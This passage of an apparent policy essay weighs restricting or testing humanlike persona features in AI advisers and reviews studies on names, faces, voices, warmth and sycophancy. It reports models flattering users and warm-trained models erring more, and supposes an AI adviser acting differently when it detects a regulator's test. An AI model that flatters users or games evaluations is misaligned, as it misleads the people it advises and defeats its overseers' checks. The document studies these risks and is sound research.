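Defenders of persona features don't have to defend all of them everywhere. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, treat human likeness as a setting that designers can turn up or down to suit users' goals. They argue that humanlike cues work when they match three things:

- the system's capability, so that users do not expect more or less than it can deliver;
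- the purpose of the interaction, including what is at stake;
- the user's culture, since a hedge like "maybe" can sound polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans.

Xiao and colleagues would still restrict some humanlike features. They would minimize behavioural cues in legal bots because these can suggest false authority. In government systems, they would minimize faces and similar cues, which can suggest an official identity. They value empathy in mental health chatbots, but warn that excessive emotion in healthcare can mislead children and older people into trusting a system too much. Their approach would presumably remove Dr. Anna's title but keep some of the persona's warmth.

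Their framework is theoretical, and they did not test it on users. It is also hard to apply to advice, because an adviser may be excellent at recognizing clots and poor at recognizing rashes but present the same persona for both. They suggest that human likeness might need to start high to draw users in and then adapt. But Maria may consult the system only once, and she decides in that first conversation whether to go for a scan.

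Xiao and colleagues also cite studies that pose a problem for the argument from algorithm aversion. Humanlike cues raise users' expectations, so one failure can leave them angrier and less satisfied than the same failure by a plainer system would. A persona might therefore make people less forgiving of an adviser's mistakes.

Their case against uniform rules is more persuasive, because users differ. *Creating an mHealth App for Colorectal Cancer Screening* suggests giving minority patients virtual health workers from their own group, because these patients have worse medical outcomes when their human providers come from a different group. Kang and Gratch, in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, studied whether social anxiety changes how much people reveal to virtual humans. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, gave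 13 young women in Pakistan a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health for two weeks. The women asked it questions that they hesitated to raise with family or friends, and often checked its answers with other people or on Google. The gender they attributed to the chatbot affected how comfortable they felt, partly because of religious beliefs about concealment. A rule written for American patients could easily get this wrong, as could a company that gave every chatbot the same female name.

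One answer is to let users choose the chatbot's personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for eight aspects of a chatbot's personality. Participants' preferences varied with the kind of support they wanted, and they reported greater trust in the chatbot. However, none of the tasks, which included discussing a nightmare, had a correct answer, so the researchers could not check whether that trust was deserved. One slider controlled "subservience", and a user who turned it up before asking for medical advice might get the sycophancy that critics fear.

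People who favour restriction can accept all these differences and still want a plain default, because preferring a warm adviser is not evidence that someone is better at judging its advice.

### Regulating results

Xiao and colleagues want designers to compare measures of human likeness with task outcomes, such as success and error rates, and adjust the humanlike cues accordingly. Their advice is for designers, but a regulator could make similar tests compulsory. The regulator would recruit people like the system's intended users, give them a mixture of right and wrong advice, and record how often they followed each. If they followed too much wrong advice, the system could not go on sale until its designers fixed the problem. The designers might remove the face, add a second opinion or improve how the system displays uncertainty.

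The main argument for regulating results is that a list of forbidden features may miss the ones that matter. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* tested eight versions of a chatbot that gave financial advice. People saw a version with humanlike wording as more human than one with a human name and photograph but machinelike wording. A ban on names and faces would not have covered wording, the stronger cue. A test of results would catch any feature that led people to follow wrong advice, including one regulators hadn't thought of.

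But the choice of measure is critical. The better adviser in the worked example is right in 25 of the 40 cases where it disagrees with the user. Suppose a regulator requires that users follow no more than 45% of the wrong advice in such cases. The persona version fails, so the company tries two repairs. One puts a warning on every message, which lowers both switching rates by 15 percentage points. The other flags only the doubtful cases. The effects of both repairs are invented for illustration.

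| Version | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Passes the 45% limit | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% | Yes | +9 |
| Persona | 70% | 50% | No | +10 |
| Persona, warning on every message | 55% | 35% | Yes | +8.5 |
| Persona, warning on doubtful cases | 68% | 42% | Yes | +10.7 |

The version with a warning on every message passes by the largest margin but leaves users with the fewest correct answers. A regulator could prevent this by also requiring that users follow at least 60% of the correct advice. The version with selective warnings would then pass and outperform the plain one. A ban on personas would have kept the selective version off the market, although the same warnings might have improved the plain version just as much.

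Supporters of restriction have two main objections to regulating results. The first is that tests come late. A company may change the underlying model after the test, and later results don't help the users whom a bad persona harms in the meantime. The second is that in some fields the right answer may never become known. As Logg and colleagues note, someone who chooses an employee can't observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Neither can a defendant who accepts a plea bargain on an adviser's recommendation.

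The other objection is that companies could game the tests. A company that designs its own test can make the wrong advice so absurd that almost everyone rejects it, whereas the dangerous errors in real use are plausible. It can also recruit alert, well-paid participants instead of frightened patients. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test, and an AI adviser could similarly behave less charmingly when it detects one.

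Cheating would be harder if an independent laboratory used secret cases, repeated its tests after major updates and checked real conversations, though this would cost money. Restrictions also have loopholes, since a company that had to delete "Dr." could still call its adviser "Anna from the clinic". But an inspector can spot a forbidden title in a minute, and testing results doesn't address the complaint that the title is a lie. A regulator could forbid false titles outright and rely on testing results for everything else.

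### Findings that would move each side

Supporters of persona features would have to back down if experiments showed that the features increase how often people follow wrong advice more than how often they follow right advice. Their case would also be much weaker if a chatbot without these features, but with the same conversational skill, got people to disclose and understand just as much.

The strongest evidence against restricting personas on grounds of calibration would be a finding that a persona got more patients to accept care they needed without making them more likely to accept bad advice. Evidence that people follow wrong advice just as often without the persona would also weaken this case for restriction. Neither finding would answer the objection that personas are deceptive.

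The case for regulating results depends on whether the tests predict what happens outside the laboratory. If advisers that pass mislead patients as often as those that fail, regulators would do better to restrict features directly, even with imperfect evidence about which ones matter. If the scores do predict real errors, and designers can reach the same score with or without a face, a ban on faces is hard to justify as a way to prevent errors.

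## Whether names, faces and voices change decisions

Most research on humanlike AI measures how people feel about a system rather than what they do with its advice. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how design affects trust, published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 relied only on users' reports of their own trust, seven combined self-reports with another measure, usually behaviour, and two measured behaviour alone.

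Only five of the 33 studies dealt with humanlike design, while 20 dealt with explanations. The five had mixed results. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, humanlike explanations produced no more trust than other explanations. A third found that presenting an AI as more human affected whether people accepted its advice, but only after the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed.

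Older research suggests that a humanlike figure affects people's opinions more than their behaviour. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee and colleagues, 2007) pooled 25 studies that compared interfaces with and without such a figure. The figure had a larger effect on questionnaire and interview answers than on behavioural measures such as task performance and memory. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) gives the average correlations as 0.16 for opinions and 0.09 for performance. Squaring these shows that the figure accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in opinions and 0.8% in performance. These averages cover very different tasks, and good performance is not the same as deference, so a face could still matter more for medical advice.

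A newer meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), examined only trust. It found that humanlike appearance and voice affected trust more in remote interaction than in person. Appearance also mattered more when the agent served people than when it collaborated with them. Maria consults Dr. Anna from home, where these features affect trust more, but the meta-analysis doesn't show whether they would also change her decision.

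### Names

Few studies have tested the effect of a name on its own. In an early experiment on driverless cars, *The Mind in the Machine*, people trusted a car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. Because the name and the voice were introduced together, their effects can't be separated.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* tested the effects of an adviser's name, picture and style separately in a financial-advice experiment. It randomly assigned 1,256 people to an adviser named "David" or "bot#156", with a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and a friendly or machinelike style. On a seven-point scale of human likeness, the friendly style raised ratings by 0.29 points and the photograph by 0.20, while the human name had almost no effect (0.007). No feature or combination significantly changed people's trust in the adviser. All of these measures came from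 questionnaires, and nobody had to invest any money.

The paper still concludes that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. This conclusion is based on how human each person thought the adviser was, not on which version they saw. People who thought it was more human trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence more thought its recommendation was less risky. But the researchers could not assign those impressions at random. Someone who already likes chatbots may find one both more human and more competent, regardless of its photograph.

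However, among people with equal trust, those who saw the adviser as more human thought its recommendation was riskier, and the overall correlation between perceived humanness and perceived risk was slightly positive (0.10). The link between humanness and lower perceived risk through trust was strongest among people who said they knew least about finance, while the link to higher perceived risk was strongest among those who said they knew most. This fits the idea that a persona reassures novices more easily than experts, but the experiment did not test whether novices would follow worse advice as a result.

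Neither experiment used a professional title. This is a serious gap, because a ban on false titles is the narrowest restriction available and probably the easiest to defend. A trial could cheaply test the effect of titles by giving people identical advice from "Dr. Anna", "Anna" or "Symptom Checker" and counting how many in each group followed it.

### Faces

Pak and colleagues recorded the decisions of 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes. Participants imagined that they had the disease and answered 30 questions about managing it. A third of the participants had no help. The rest used a simulated smartphone app that recommended an answer to each question, and 10 of its 30 recommendations were wrong. The app showed half of its users a picture of gears and the other half a photograph of a smiling young doctor. Users could agree with a recommendation, disagree,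 or accept a 30-second penalty to "peek" at the other options first.

The researchers scored these actions for dependence from 1 to 4, giving 4 for agreeing at once, 3 for agreeing after a peek, 2 for disagreeing after a peek and 1 for disagreeing at once.

| | Students, gears | Students, doctor | Older adults, gears | Older adults, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
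| Dependence score (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

The doctor's photograph increased dependence in both age groups but raised trust only among the students, so a questionnaire alone would have missed its effect on the older adults.

The small differences in accuracy between the two versions could be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction. Without the app, students answered only 49% of the questions correctly and older adults 54%, while the app was right 67% of the time, so following it more readily should have helped a little. Someone who agreed with every recommendation would have scored slightly higher than the people who saw the doctor.

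The experiment leaves the main question about calibration open, because its dependence score combines responses to right and wrong advice. It was also small, with 60 people using the app. The photograph added both a human face and a medical profession, and a third version showing the same woman in ordinary clothes would have separated their effects.

*Do not fear your robot overlords* describes a cleaner test of appearance, in which following the machine was always a mistake. In two experiments, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing misleading details. The statement had supposedly been prepared by a robot that looked human, robotic or something in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew their attention to their trust in the robot. This is direct evidence against the claim that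 a human appearance increases overreliance, although reading a robot's statement is quite different from asking it for advice.

Animating an AI's face may do little to increase trust either. *Facial expressions in conversational AI* (2025) reports that facial expressions increased empathy but not trust.

A humanlike appearance might matter more once an adviser has made mistakes. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell less, especially when people were more uncertain. The differences largely disappeared when the agents also behaved in humanlike ways to repair trust.

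The research on algorithm aversion suggested that Maria might forgive Dr. Anna a false alarm that she would hold against a plain program. De Visser and colleagues' result supports this, at least for trust. But the advisers in their study really were getting worse, so people should have trusted them less. Forgiveness is useful when a good adviser makes an isolated error, but dangerous when something like a faulty update has made the adviser unreliable and the user can find out only from its mistakes.

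The effect may not be robust. In a replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The accuracy of the advice fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers recorded people's decisions as well as their trust, and found little evidence that trust in any of the four was resilient.

### Voices and the word "I"

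Speech can make the same information seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 American adults scripted answers from what looked like a language model, on subjects including health, medication and careers. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. Each answer began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

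People who heard the voice saw the system as more human and rated its answers as more accurate, though the gain was smaller for medication and careers. The system's use of "I" raised accuracy ratings only for medication and lowered them for careers. Neither feature changed ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness or had a general effect on whether people said they would check an answer elsewhere.

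Oddly, people thought it less risky to rely on the medication answers when the system said "I". They were asked how risky it would be *if the system were wrong*, and a wrong answer about a drug does the same harm whatever the pronoun. The pronoun may have improved people's general impression of the answer, which then affected their risk ratings. All of these results are ratings, so they don't show whether the pronoun changes people's decisions.

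Röthlingshöfer and colleagues ran the experiment on voice that comes closest to Maria's situation. They had 81 people read eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence, heard an AI recommendation, and then chose and rated again. The AI agreed with their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

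For half the cases, an expressive synthetic voice gave the recommendation, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um". For the other half, the voice was flat, slightly slow and lower in pitch. The wording for each diagnosis was identical apart from the hesitations, and the researchers matched the loudness.

Over the 648 trials, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by 0.09. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement.

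The voice had no detectable effect on any of this. The smallest p-value was .282, far above the conventional threshold of .05. People did rate the expressive voice as more human, warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent, so the ratings alone would have suggested that the voice mattered.

The experiment has important limits. The researchers recruited 16 people at a live event and the rest through their extended networks, and 85% of the sample was under 35. Participants judged invented patients, not their own symptoms. Most importantly, no diagnosis counted as correct. The researchers are not doctors and did not have the cases clinically validated. The results therefore can't show whether participants deferred too much or too little when they changed 45.7% of contradicted diagnoses, or whether the voice affected their ability to tell good advice from bad.

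Failing to detect a difference also does not prove that the two voices are equivalent. The coefficients in the paper's statistical model imply that a typical participant switched in about 45% of contradicted cases with the humanlike voice and 42% with the machinelike one. Each voice had only 162 such cases, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 11 percentage points either way, assuming the cases are independent. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and the 10-point rise assumed in the worked example. The estimates of voice's effect on confidence are more precise, and a large effect is unlikely.

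Participants also thought that both voices sounded fairly artificial. The best current synthetic voices might produce a stronger contrast.

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, found that voices changed choices. They asked 101 people to pick the more appealing of two meals, four times. For 73 of them, an older synthetic voice described one meal and a more natural voice described the other. These participants tended to choose the meal that the natural voice described (p = .033), an effect the researchers call small to medium. Yet participants ranked the voice as the least important of seven possible influences on their choices.

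Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Choosing a meal has low stakes and no right answer, so people have little to weigh against a pleasant voice. The meal experiment also had people choose between options described by different voices, whereas an adviser normally has one voice. And the natural voices were easier to understand and much faster, at 150 and 180 words per minute compared with 100. People may have preferred the description that was easier to follow, in which case human likeness mattered little. Dubiel and colleagues also cite a study in which an older type of synthetic voice seemed more trustworthy than a more natural one.

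How a voice speaks may matter more than how human it sounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tried to mislead 36 people with synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. When the voice sounded authoritative, the share of people who selected the answer it promoted rose from 22.7% to 77.3% in a question-answering task, where the aim was to get people to accept misinformation, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in a shopping task. These effects are large, but the sample was small and the researchers had designed the voices to manipulate. The result is better evidence of what a company could do if it tried than of how an ordinary assistant with a pleasant voice affects decisions.

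Other experiments suggest that voice can influence behaviour in more than one direction. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, found that people were less likely to grant a permission when a voice asked for it, but that changing the speed of the words "accept" and "decline" shifted decisions towards acceptance. Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people invested more money in a system with a standard southern English accent than in one with a regional accent, but only when the system was giving them good returns. The accent therefore seems to have increased reliance only when the system's performance justified it.

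### Faces, names and tone together

Real products usually combine several persona features, which together might have an effect that none has alone. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested such a combination with panels of three AI advisers. The study examined whether humanlike advisers would put people under more pressure to conform, as a group of human colleagues might.

Japanese crowd workers each made 50 predictions about one question, which was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered once, read the advice and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. The advisers were plain for 89 workers, while for another 88 each adviser had a photograph of a face, a name and a conversational tone.

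The experiment is especially useful because it measures responses to right and wrong advice separately. The table shows how often people switched to the panel's majority answer when it differed from their own. The last column gives discrimination, the gap between the switching rates for right and wrong advice.

| Prediction | Panel | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
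| Income | Plain | 65% | 62% | 3 points |
| Income | Humanlike | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| Reoffending | Plain | 43% | 32% | 11 points |
| Reoffending | Humanlike | 46% | 26% | 20 points |
| Dating | Plain | 48% | 42% | 6 points |
| Dating | Humanlike | 55% | 44% | 11 points |

Tsuchiya and Baba found no significant difference between the plain and humanlike panels in accuracy or in any measure of reliance. People were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong with the humanlike panels, which is the opposite of what supporters of restriction would predict, but differences of this size could easily be chance. They did this poorly with both versions. Even without a persona, people who consulted the plain panel about income followed its wrong advice almost as often as its right advice.

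Across the three tasks, the humanlike panels raised switching by an average of about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so a rise of 10 points is about the largest consistent with the data. The advisers' recommendations had a far larger effect than how human the advisers seemed. People who saw the plain panels switched 28 to 40 points more often when all three advisers agreed than when one dissented.

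Tsuchiya and Baba recruited the humanlike group later and compared it with people from their earlier study. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to a panel, which weakens the comparison. Those predicting incomes reported feeling more in control of their decisions with the humanlike panel, and those predicting dates reported finding it more useful. One person complained that the third adviser, William, "felt a bit pushy".

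Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the appearance of expert authority might create more pressure than human likeness does. The other experiments fit this idea. Pak and colleagues' photograph showed a doctor, and Zhang and colleagues' most persuasive voice was an authoritative one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' voices seemed equally competent to listeners and had no detectable effect on decisions. These studies are few and small, and they differ in many other ways, so the idea is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a rule against white coats and false titles would reduce misplaced deference more than a rule against faces would.

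## Whether conversational warmth changes deference and accuracy

A warm manner can affect a decision in two ways. It may make Maria more willing to follow Dr. Anna's advice, as a name or a face might. Training a language model to sound warm can also change the advice itself. Experiments that give everyone the same advice in different tones can detect only the first effect. To detect the second, researchers have to compare answers from models with and without that training.

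### How people respond to a warm adviser

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* tests the first effect in two studies of 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then described what had made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and its speed (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

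The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of the chatbot, which varied two sets of features separately. One set included a name, a human icon instead of a robot, informal wording with emojis, and humanlike delays. The other consisted of empathy, warmth and sociable behaviour such as follow-up questions. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

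Each set of features raised ratings of human likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised them by 0.39. People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, but they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, or trust it more. In a trust game with real rewards, people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The difference in points entrusted to the most and least humanlike versions was almost exactly zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

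The results varied by country. In Brazil, humanlike features raised the trust people reported, while in Japan the version with a name and human icon but no added warmth lowered it. These comparisons are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country.

The researchers deliberately kept the chats to everyday topics such as food, so the study did not test high-stakes advice. Entrusting points to a chatbot also differs from accepting its assessment of a swollen leg. The study is good evidence against the claim that humanlike design makes people everywhere more trusting, but it does not show how a frightened patient would respond.

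One possible explanation for the result is that trust depends mainly on competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly students, talk to a chatbot about topics ranging from biology to relationships. The chatbot's instructions set its warmth and competence separately, each at one of three levels. The table shows the difference between the lowest and highest levels, on seven-point scales.

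| Change in the chatbot | Human likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Least to most warm | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Least to most competent | no significant effect | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human but only slightly more trustworthy. Nearly all of its effect came between the low and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot warmer may achieve little. The comparison relies entirely on ratings, and it probably overstates how much competence matters in real products, because few companies would sell a chatbot as incompetent as the worst version.

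Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in two kinds of empathy. Recognizing what the user felt raised trust by about half a point. Appearing to share the feeling made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust.

### Warmth and decisions

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded the decisions of 199 people answering six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Half the participants saw neutrally worded answers, while the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web before choosing.

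Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). Someone who had a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, as the data are compatible with a 1.1-fold to 3.9-fold increase in the odds.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize this increase in overreliance. But warmth also raised the odds of agreeing with a *right* answer by a factor of 1.9 (p = .057). The two estimates are nearly the same, although the p-value for overreliance is just below .05 and this one is just above it. This resembles the equal shift in the worked example, where the persona made the user more willing to switch without changing how well she could tell right advice from wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on people's accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

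It also did not detectably change whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Checking seemed to be more of a personal habit, since 82 people visited other websites for every question and 63 did so for none. The neutral version was fairly warm. People rated its warmth 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the version with emojis, so a colder adviser might have produced a larger difference.

The same researchers found no such effect on a policy decision. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting aside money for risks. After people had decided whether to approve this budget, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 argued that the experts were exaggerating. It made the same arguments to everyone, but added greetings, praise and emojis for some people. For some, it also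 related the arguments to their job or hobbies.

Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54–60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Warmth had no detectable effect on these decisions (p = .607). Without the personal references, the warm assistant was less persuasive by another measure. It lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than the neutral assistant did. This difference disappeared when the references were included.

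Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent or too eager to persuade. The budget had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgement became worse. It does show that an assistant without a warm manner can change the minds of more than half of the people who had accepted the experts' recommendation.

### Sycophancy in a friendly or neutral tone

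Warmth and sycophancy are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Saying "I'm so sorry, that sounds worrying" is warm, while telling a patient with a blood clot "You're right, it's only a cramp" is sycophantic, even in a flat tone.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured a broad form of sycophancy, in which a model endorses what a user has done. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

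The researchers then asked 804 people to imagine being the person at fault in one of four such disputes. Each person read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Each reply had two versions, the original and one that GPT-4o rewrote in the tone of a close friend, with the same content (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

People who read an endorsement rated themselves about 2 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who read a criticism. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to apologize or make amends. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either judgement and did not significantly change the effect of the endorsement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to be a remedy.

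The study had no neutral reply, so the 2-point difference compares the effects of two opposite opinions. The disputes were also about matters such as household responsibilities. But the effect persisted, though smaller, when 800 other people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They felt about 1 point more in the right after talking to a sycophantic version than after a critical one.

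In another experiment, people were just as susceptible when they believed the reply came from an AI as when they believed it came from a person, even though they trusted the AI less. Endorsements also had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. These results complicate the case for restriction. A plain adviser that agrees with Maria may be no safer than a charming one, and if its plainness makes it seem impartial, she might take its agreement more seriously. That last possibility is speculative, since the machinelike tone did not have a significantly larger effect in the experiment.

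People also rated the sycophantic replies higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep chatbots sycophantic, whatever their persona.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide most of the evidence on the second effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples, as many companies do to adapt models to their own products.

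They began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its factual content. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reuses their rewriting instructions, shows that they asked GPT-4o to write like "someone's closest and most supportive friend". The researchers then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

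Finally, they gave the original and warm models the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four, by 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge, 5.4 for conspiracy theories, 8.4 for misconceptions and 8.6 for medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

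The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, the user says they are feeling down, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
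| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This pattern is troubling for medical advice because patients are often upset and often already have a theory about what is wrong. If Maria writes that she is miserable and thinks she has pulled a muscle, she gives a warm-trained model both cues that made the errors more frequent.

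In the worked example, the original adviser was right in 25 of 40 disagreements. Suppose warm training makes it adopt the user's mistaken answer in 8 of those 25 cases. That would add 8 errors per 100 cases, close to the increase in errors on medical questions. The user would be just as willing to switch, but in those 8 cases she would no longer receive advice that would correct her.

| | Original model | Warm-trained model |
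|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the adviser is right | 25 | 17 |
| Disagreements in which the adviser is wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Correct answers gained (60% of the first row) | 15 | 10.2 |
| Correct answers lost (40% of the second row) | 6 | 6 |
| Net change in correct answers | +9 | +4.2 |

The advice now helps the user less than half as much. By comparison, making her 10 percentage points more likely to switch changed the original result by only one answer. Her discrimination is still 20 points, so a regulator who measured only how often people followed right and wrong advice would miss this loss.

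Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. A company that ran only these standard tests could easily conclude that the training did no harm.

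The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the kind of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models'. This suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors.

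The researchers also instructed three models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy often fell, but by less than after training and less consistently. The worst declines were 14 and 12 points, in two models when users stated false beliefs. So a company that only adds "be warm and caring" to a chatbot's instructions still risks making it less accurate, but the risk is smaller than with training.

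### The dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data is the main cause of such declines. In their view, training a model on long, casual chats makes it worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats. They fine-tuned three small models on about ten times as many conversations of the same kind, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the models' scores on the medical exam questions that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

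| Model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did as much harm as training on the warm ones. This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which lost little or nothing. Size may explain some of the difference, since all three of these models have around 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while Ibrahim and colleagues did their cold training on larger models. The cold style may also have helped with factual questions because it was concise and direct. In that case, comparing warm models with cold ones would exaggerate the harm done by warmth.

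A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They trained the models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were professional for medicine, firm where a model might flatter the user, and warm for emotional support.

With these examples, uniform warmth barely affected the medical scores, which stayed within 2 points of the originals. But it lowered scores on an honesty test, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The three models originally scored 50%, 31% and 68%. They scored 27%, 22% and 55% after uniformly warm training, and 42%, 51% and 62% after training with varied tones. The varied version did 2 to 4 points worse on the medical exam. So warmth may do little damage to a model's knowledge and still make the model more likely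 to contradict that knowledge under pressure.

Shi and colleagues also found that emotional messages could worsen a model's medical reasoning even when it had not been trained to be warm. The original Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29% when the user expressed emotion, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. But emotional messages also made models slightly less sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm models did especially badly when users were both emotional and mistaken.

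The link between an agreeable manner and sycophancy probably differs from model to model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters. The agreeable persona made some models considerably more sycophantic, but in others it made no difference or reduced sycophancy.

It is also unclear why training a model to be warm would cause errors. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may learn from human writing that kind people avoid contradicting others, or they may learn to avoid contradiction from human raters who reward pleasant answers over correct ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) casts some doubt on the second explanation. It finds that the signals in raters' preferences are mixed but "largely appropriate", and traces the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the instructions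 for the judge that scores the model's answers.

### Newer models and possible remedies

Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024, and Shi and colleagues used small models in their training experiments, so neither study shows how much accuracy a leading model of late 2026 would lose through warm training. *FIGS* (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic, and rarely cold, in conversations of several turns. Because 94% of the failures came after the first reply, a test that asks each question once would miss most of them.

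Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic. But they also became more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. Two of four models still had this problem when the instructions explicitly allowed warmth. An adviser with this problem might correctly send Maria for a scan but treat her justified worry as an overreaction, which might make her less willing to ask next time.

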